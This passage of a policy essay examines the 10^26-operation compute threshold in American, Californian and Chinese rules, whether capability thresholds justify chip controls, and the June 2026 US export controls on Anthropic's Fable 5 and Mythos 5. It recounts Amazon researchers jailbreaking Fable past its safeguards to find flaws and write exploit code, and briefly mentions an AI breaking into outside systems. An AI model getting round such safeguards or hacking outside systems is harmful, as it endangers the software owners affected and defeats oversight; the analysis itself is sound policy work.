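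An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country, although BIS made an exception for many transfers by companies based in the United States and its close allies. BIS also claimed authority over some weights that developers had trained abroad on controlled American chips.

Exceeding the same number now meant needing an export licence, a much heavier consequence than reporting, and the definition of danger that had accompanied the number no longer affected the outcome. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence to export the weights, even after showing that the model gave no help with weapons. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have needed none under this entry, even if it had failed every safety test. BIS justified the rule partly by the fear that AI would help non-experts make weapons, but compute was only a rough proxy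 for that ability.

BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, since requiring a licence achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something better. Most developers' safety thresholds do not adjust for what is already available.

Exporters never had to comply with 4E091, because BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before its main requirements were due to apply.

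### California's coverage test

California used the same number for its original purpose, safety reporting. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that also relied on 10^26 operations, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same figure.

The National Law Review explains that SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* also counts computing power that a developer intends to use, so the law can apply before training is complete. A developer above this threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and has further duties if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, but it does not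 need a licence to send its model abroad.

California's legislature made the number hard to change. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and took away the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to lawmakers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align its recommendations with a federal definition if there is one. California could therefore adopt a figure that Congress chose for its own reasons, without anyone testing again whether it identifies dangerous models.

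### China's draft catalogue

The number appeared again in October 2026, this time in proposed Chinese export rules. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部 (2026)) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They took public comments until 15 November.

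An annex to the announcement sets out the technical scope. For AI models, 10^26 operations is one of three alternative tests, so a developer below that figure can still fall under the catalogue by meeting either of the others. Numerical limits are normal in such lists. The draft's entry for one solar technology, for example, starts at production lines that make 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year.

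*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a ministry spokesperson on what the draft would mean for AI companies. The ministry would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Installing a restricted model on a customer's systems abroad would count as an export, but selling access to it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not, because the technology would stay in China. A company could get an automatic licence to install the model on its own cloud servers abroad or to release its AI technology as open source. The draft does not cover technology that is already public.

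Those are proposals, but a lighter duty has applied since the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal on a ministry website. This covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, foreign takeovers of the technology's Chinese owner, and any other cases the ministry adds by notice. The exporter must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The duty also applies to exports that were under way on 16 October. The final catalogue would require a Chinese developer over the threshold to get permission for a transfer. For now, the developer only has to report it, much as an American developer had to report its training plans in 2023.

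The ministry's reasons overlap with those of Western safety frameworks. The technologies it would ban include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and those it would restrict include the use of AI to help find software flaws. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and said that AI must remain under human control. Unlike the threshold of 10^26 operations, these two entries describe a dangerous use directly, but neither sets a level of ability that a model must reach in a test.

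The ministry probably took the number from American rules, but the evidence is circumstantial. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), the state broadcaster's transcript of the ministry's answers, mentions international practice and controls in other major economies but does not name a particular rule as the source of the figure.

| Use of 10^26 operations | What a developer over the line must do | Status in early December 2026 |
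|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export entry 4E091, January 2025 | Get a licence before exporting unpublished weights, unless an exception applies | Never enforced; BIS announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
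| China's draft catalogue, October 2026 | Get a licence before exporting the restricted technology | Draft; comments closed 15 November |
| China's interim registration, October 2026 | Register before exporting the listed technology | In force |

### From chips to capability

Training compute connects the chip controls to the model controls, because it depends on how many chips a developer has and how long it runs them:

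**training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds**

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable figure. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one chip performs:

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

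Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.

The H200, which the United States now lets Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers, does these calculations at the same speed as the H100, so a developer would also need about 32,000 of them. With the slower H20, the developer would need about 217,000 chips, assuming it used them equally well.

By the same calculation, a country limited to 50,000 advanced chips under the Diffusion Rule could have passed the rule's model-weights threshold of 10^26 operations in 58 days by using them all on one training run. With 1,700 chips, the largest order that needed no licence, the run would have taken more than four and a half years. The chip limits therefore complemented the control on weights, since a buyer in January 2025 could not have got near the threshold with one small order.

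That changes as developers find better training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, meaning that developers need a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. After two years:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed for 90 days |
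|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with about half of one licence-free order. The sixfold yearly drop in required compute is an average, and the drop will be slower for some abilities. But even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, the same capability would need a ninth of the compute after two years, so a fixed compute threshold cannot correspond to the same level of danger for long.

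### What the number still catches

Some of the world's best models have stayed below the training-compute threshold in California's SB 53, although lawyers expected it to cover a growing number of models when the law passed. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that faster computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold.

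On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed the low compute use to rapid progress in algorithms.

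*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

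Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations in training, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the threshold still covers the most powerful Claude models but misses many slightly less powerful ones. Nesov is an outsider, however, and the leading developers keep most of their training figures secret.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California's SB 53 did not cover the episode in which OpenAI's AI broke into outside systems. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports the view of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that a law based only on 10^26 operations will miss some capable models, as it did with the Hugging Face breach.

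McCandlish wants to keep compute thresholds. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. At the rate Ho and colleagues give, though, a tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of progress.

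Some compute threshold is still worth keeping. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a threshold can give a government notice before there is a model to test. Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model look weaker by testing it badly, but to reduce training compute it has to use fewer chips or train for less time, which usually makes the model less capable. An inspector can compare the declared total with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills. A threshold also spares universities and small companies the expense of testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

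Developers can get around a training-compute threshold. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets them benefit from computation they didn't perform. They can also let a finished model use more computation to answer each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute. Both methods are expensive and limited, but they weaken the link between a model's training compute and what a user can do with it.

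The size of one run is also a poor measure of a company's total resources. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about seventy times as much. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His disclosure is therefore strong evidence against relying on a threshold for individual models, but much weaker evidence that chips no longer matter.

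Other simple measures have similar problems. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers pace their work using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objects that it misses everything those later stages add. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate loss on different data, so a trade official could not use it to compare their models. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, check whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI research they carry out, and give outside evaluators access to its internal processes.

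California may be moving the same way. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to meet, with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

A safety regulator and an export official who start with the same 10^26 threshold would have good reason to move it in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models, as Anthropic proposes. An export official trying to protect a technological lead has reason to raise it, because officials with that aim should stop controlling things that competitors can already get. BIS did this when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and China's ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from its catalogue.

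## Does crossing a safety threshold support restricting chips?

When a developer finds that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it learns something about that model. An official who wants to use the finding as a reason to withhold chips from another country needs a longer argument:

1. A model has, or soon will have, a dangerous ability.
2. Building such a model takes many advanced chips.
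3. The target country lacks those chips and cannot make enough of them.
4. Its government, or people who use its models, would misuse the ability.
5. They have no other way to get it.
6. The restriction delays them for long enough to matter.

A crossed threshold is evidence for only the first of the six claims. If each claim is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. Most of the claims are matters of degree, so a restriction can do some good even if one of them is only partly true. But strong evidence that a model is dangerous cannot make up for weak evidence about chips.

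### From a dangerous ability to a shortage of chips

The word "crossed" makes the first claim sound more certain than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the one biological threshold that leading developers broadly share. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. These people would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, so the Forum recommends that developers use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards.

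Some researchers think developers' tests instead understate the risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that such work takes hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. But their evidence is a set of dialogues, which is much weaker than watching a novice succeed in a laboratory.

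The second claim holds for the most capable models when they first appear, but it weakens afterwards because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach the same level of ability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that these improvements also help developers with more chips, who therefore stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. This is a good reply, but it changes the purpose of the restriction from keeping a rival below a threshold to staying ahead of that rival. A country that wants to stay ahead has reason to restrict chips whether or not any model has crossed a threshold.

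The evidence for the third claim is strong if the claim is about chips made in China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would therefore be roughly 4% of Nvidia's, which matches the figure in Anthropic's 2028 paper. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the machines that make the densest chips out of China. Their colleague Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

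A company can take over a market that its foreign rival is leaving and still make few chips by world standards, so news from the Chinese market can give the wrong impression of how many chips Chinese companies make. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese chip designers were set to dominate sales of AI servers in China. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips there even though Washington had approved sales, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

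### Misuse, other routes and delay

A capability test doesn't show how a government would use a model. For the fourth claim, supporters of controls point to the Chinese state's record of surveillance, censorship and hacking. They also assume that the state could obtain a private developer's best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's 2028 paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, but he grants that this assumption has some merit. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige an AI developer to tell the government about flaws its model finds, but it is unclear which companies and which flaws the rules cover.

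Ding also shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression spreading around the world. Ding cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and that Chinese internet technology is no more likely to make other governments repressive. This objection is weaker against the claim that AI would strengthen repression inside China, because surveillance there already relies on facial recognition and large databases.

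Much of the evidence against the fifth claim comes from supporters of controls. Anthropic points to reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips the United States bans from sale to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that chip controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and prevent rental through the cloud, and that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

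In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close the rental route. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and the rule makes it harder for data centres anywhere to rent such chips to Chinese companies. American technology companies could get exceptions. Chips already in place are harder to control. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their advanced chips until further notice.

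Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic argues that having fewer chips would hinder this too, since distillation still takes a good deal of computing power. Chip controls don't provide this protection once a developer has published a model's weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

For the sixth claim, rough arithmetic gives an idea of the delay. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Suppose a Chinese developer can use only an eleventh of the compute that an American developer used to reach some threshold, and has to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the wait is:

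log 11 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 16 months

If the Chinese developer's own compute also doubles each year, its effective compute grows by a factor of 6 × 2 = 12 annually:

log 11 ÷ log 12 ≈ 1 year

Copying American models would shorten the delay, and starting with worse algorithms would lengthen it. Both results are at the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and longer than the lead of at least several months that it estimated in May. So tighter controls could plausibly delay China from crossing the threshold by about a year, but would not prevent it permanently.

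The value of a year's lead depends on how the leading country uses it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of loosening AI rules to win a race, accepts that such a lead might be worth a sacrifice if it let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. It argues that racing makes little sense if rivals get the same dangerous abilities a few months later and the race has created new risks in the meantime. A short delay is easiest to use against cyberattacks, because defenders with early access to a model can find and fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable one.

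### Novices, states and AI research

The argument works much better for some thresholds than for others.

| What the threshold measures | Who would gain most | Support for restricting a country's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known weapons | People with little training, in any country | Weak against a state with its own experts; stronger if its developers publish weights |
| Help for experts with new or more dangerous weapons | Skilled groups and modest state programmes | Moderate, and weaker against a major military power |
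| Automation of AI research | Developers with many chips | Strongest, because chips are an input to the research itself |

The threshold developers agree on most is whether a model helps novices. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring how much models help low-skilled people. But China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and does not need AI for basic scientific training. If an American model can guide a novice through work that Chinese state scientists already know how to do, that is not evidence that a similar model would make the Chinese state more dangerous.

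A few developers also had thresholds for more capable groups. Anthropic's CBRN-4, as it stood then, concerned substantial help for "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Microsoft distinguished between helping an expert with a known threat and helping one with a novel threat. These thresholds are closer to export officials' concerns, but "moderately resourced" does not describe China's programme well. A finding that a model had crossed one of them would better support restrictions on a smaller state seeking weapons it does not have.

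The novice threshold matters more for models with published weights, because a terrorist anywhere could download them. If Chinese developers were likely to publish a model above the novice threshold, limiting their chips might delay its release. This argument is reasonable, but it applies to developers in any country. One of the three models that Brent and McKelvey tested was Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had published. A rule about publishing dangerous models would address the hazard more directly than chip controls in the countries that adopted it. Anthropic also observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from publishing their best models, which weakens the novice argument for chip controls.

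Thresholds for AI research bear most directly on national competition, and the evidence about them changed in November 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the part of its AI research threshold about dramatically faster progress. The same week, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation inside the company. According to Cotra, METR found that capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted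 most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Cotra's explanation of the doubling shows why chips matter here. Overall progress depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If AI has doubled the overall pace by improving algorithms alone, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally:

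**algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)**

With no extra compute for experiments, a speed-up of two to three times then requires four to nine times as much effective labour, which Anthropic gets from AI. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a chip shortage would slow a developer. One with equally good researchers but an eleventh of the compute would improve its algorithms at about 30% of the pace (1 ÷ √11). The slowdown might be larger once AI does much of the research, because AI researchers also run on chips.

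*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is less favourable to controls. It examines a set of known algorithmic techniques and estimates how many could still have been discovered under limits on compute. The results suggest that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. But past techniques are an uncertain guide to research by large numbers of AI agents. METR's finding is a reason to give more weight to Cotra's model, although that model is deliberately simple and neither METR nor Cotra tested what happens when a developer loses access to chips.

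Crossing an AI research threshold does not automatically strengthen the case for tighter export controls. If AI is already speeding up the leading American developer's work, that developer's lead may grow under the existing rules. In December, Kaplan warned against letting AI improve itself without human oversight. That danger exists in American laboratories regardless of China's chip supply.

### How much evidence is enough?

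Controlling too little lets adversaries get technology with military uses, but controlling too much weakens American companies and encourages foreign competitors. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, describes this dilemma in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS. Reinsch thinks there may be no right answer, but a simple rule at least shows how reducing one error increases the other.

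Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *C* the cost of acting if it is not, and *L* the harm that acting averts if it is, after subtracting the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected waste:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives:

**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

Suppose L is 20, in any unit. If a developer's safeguards cost 1, they are worth having once p exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If a trade restriction costs 10, p must exceed 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. If p is 15%, the expected benefit of either measure is 0.15 × 20 = 3. The expected waste is 0.85 for the safeguards and 8.5 for the restriction, so only the safeguards are worth adopting.

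A precautionary activation can justify safeguards without justifying a ban. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had concluded only that it could not rule out the danger. That may well be enough to justify a measure with small downsides, but anyone who cites it to support one with serious downsides has to show that the danger is likely, or that the harm would be very large.

The rule assumes that both measures avert the same harm. It also treats the probability as the same for both, although safeguards need fewer of the six claims to be true. Changing the cost or the harm can change the answer a great deal:

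| Measure | Cost if needless (C) | Harm averted (L) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Chip restriction | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Chip restriction that averts only half as much harm | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Chip restriction against a harm ten times as large | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The last row explains much of the disagreement over chip controls. Someone who expects powerful AI to decide the balance of power between states can support a restriction on a 5% chance, while someone who expects an ordinary commercial technology with some dangerous uses will want much more evidence, even if they agree completely about the test results. Even with the larger harm, though, safeguards still need less evidence than chip controls, because safeguards costing 1 would be worthwhile above 0.5%.

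The rule also assumes that officials decide only once. If better evidence will arrive soon and waiting would do little harm, they may do better to wait even when p is above the line. They have less reason to wait if the delay would make the measure useless.

Finally, the rule does not specify who should choose its values. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) criticise AI developers for deciding how much risk society should accept, especially in military uses of AI, and for citing an arms race with China to justify those decisions. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should judge whether it is acceptable. By this reasoning, a developer's tests can help estimate p, but the developer has no special authority over C or L, since most of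 the cost of a trade restriction falls on other people.

### The case for acting early

Supporters of controls have a strong argument for acting before a Chinese model crosses a threshold. By the time it does, its developer would already have the chips, and taking them from a working data centre is much harder than refusing to ship them. The developer might also have published the weights, which nobody can recall. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly argues that export controls, because they operate at the border, are one of the few tools that can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before it happens.

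Supporters of chip restrictions can use American developers' thresholds to forecast what Chinese models will be able to do. If an American model can already do something dangerous, a Chinese model with similar resources will probably be able to do it within a year or two. The faster AI advances, the less time officials have between an American model crossing a threshold and a Chinese model crossing it.

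People can make the same argument for early action with hardly any evidence. BIS restricted chips in 2022, before any developer had a safety framework, and its reasons for acting early would have been just as good if later models had passed every safety test. A crossed threshold makes the forecast more credible, but the argument must also specify which test results would count against a restriction. Otherwise, supporters could use any result to justify controls, by saying either that the danger has arrived or that there is still time to prevent it.

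### Ding's objections

Ding mainly criticizes the 2028 paper's timeline. Anthropic expects AI to shift the balance of power within a few years and argues that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding also argues that China is slow to adopt new technology widely, so a Chinese model as good as the best American one would not make the two countries equally powerful. Chinese businesses, for instance, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

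If AI's main effect on national power is ten or more years away, a lead of one or two years is worth less and the long-term drawbacks of controls matter more. Ding adds that Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" comes from the rapid development cycle in the Ukraine war, where observers have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

A reader commented that Ding's post hardly considers whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Ding does address this, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around managing it. Ding thinks such changes would be far harder for a whole economy or army. METR's later finding supports the reader's point about how fast AI can develop, but doesn't show that institutions can absorb it quickly.

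Ding's history is good evidence against a sudden change in the military balance, but much weaker evidence about the hazards that safety frameworks cover. A small group of hackers can use a new model without the reorganisation an army would need, and an AI company can use one in its own research as soon as it works. Slow diffusion therefore weakens the broad case for chip controls more than the case based on cyberattacks or AI research.

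Ding also warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and encourage companies to build supply chains that future American controls cannot reach. Some supporters of restrictions accept part of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international agreement to limit the spread of advanced chips, concedes that the agreement would create incentives to smuggle chips, find methods that need less compute and build domestic chip industries.

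Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make the most advanced chips or enough high-bandwidth memory. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips would make a "huge" difference to China's AI development and dismissed the concern that importing them would slow the country's efforts to make its own. If the executive is right about imports, withholding chips does not speed up those efforts much either. Somala and Bye's forecast supports Anthropic up to 2030 but does not settle what happens in the 2030s, the period that most concerns Ding.

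Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, as if American and Chinese AI were separate. The two industries overlap. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A policymaker can also reject both scenarios and still support some controls, for instance on chipmaking machines but not on older chips.

The last disagreement is about whether a large lead improves safety. Like Amodei in 2025, Anthropic argues that a close race discourages caution. It adds that China will be more willing to cooperate on AI safety if the United States has a large lead. Ding is not convinced that a large lead makes anyone safer and cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. In the version where each team knows only its own ability, adding teams makes the outcome more dangerous when capability is low and less dangerous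 when it is high. This result concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's view. Anthropic does not offer strong evidence for that view either.

Ding's more practical worry is that tighter controls will damage cooperation, especially if governments later want to use features built into chips to verify an AI agreement. Ding accepts that controls might be worth this damage but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge it. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November, just before President Trump was due to meet President Xi. The two leaders still discussed AI, so new controls do not rule out talks. Verification through chips would require much more of China, which would have to let American-designed hardware report on its data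 centres after years of American efforts to keep that hardware out.

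## What happened when the United States put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the law behind its chip controls to limit who could use two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The immediate cause was a report of a jailbreak. The department required a licence before any foreign national could access the models, and Anthropic responded by shutting both down worldwide. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later. No official is on record as citing a developer's capability threshold, though one described an informal government threshold.

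### From release to shutdown

Since April, Anthropic had been sharing an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with selected companies through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing software flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the project began with 12 partners and then added about 40 more American software companies, in consultation with security agencies.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable's safeguards include classifiers that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards because its users need help with security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos.

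Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers got around some of the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials.

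An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued the problem was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

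The export controls still allowed Americans to use both models. But "foreign person" included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed online.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Bloomberg also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Readers have to piece together the government's reasons from interviews, testimony and posts on X, many from people with a stake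 in the outcome.

### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of a product reaching people who should not have it, and considered the safeguards appropriate.

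Fable stayed under the licence requirement for four more days, even though it has more safeguards than Mythos. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could access the underlying model, because they could vet a list of organisations but not Fable's users.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter gives no criteria for bringing it back and promises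 no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic had been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years, but it now did so knowing that the Commerce Department could reimpose controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He was talking about developers that do not follow the process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets them offer models to the government for up to 30 days before release.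 That process is voluntary, and the order explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advises the president, gave the administration's side on X the day after the shutdown. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials then reluctantly issued the export control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

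Anthropic said it had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

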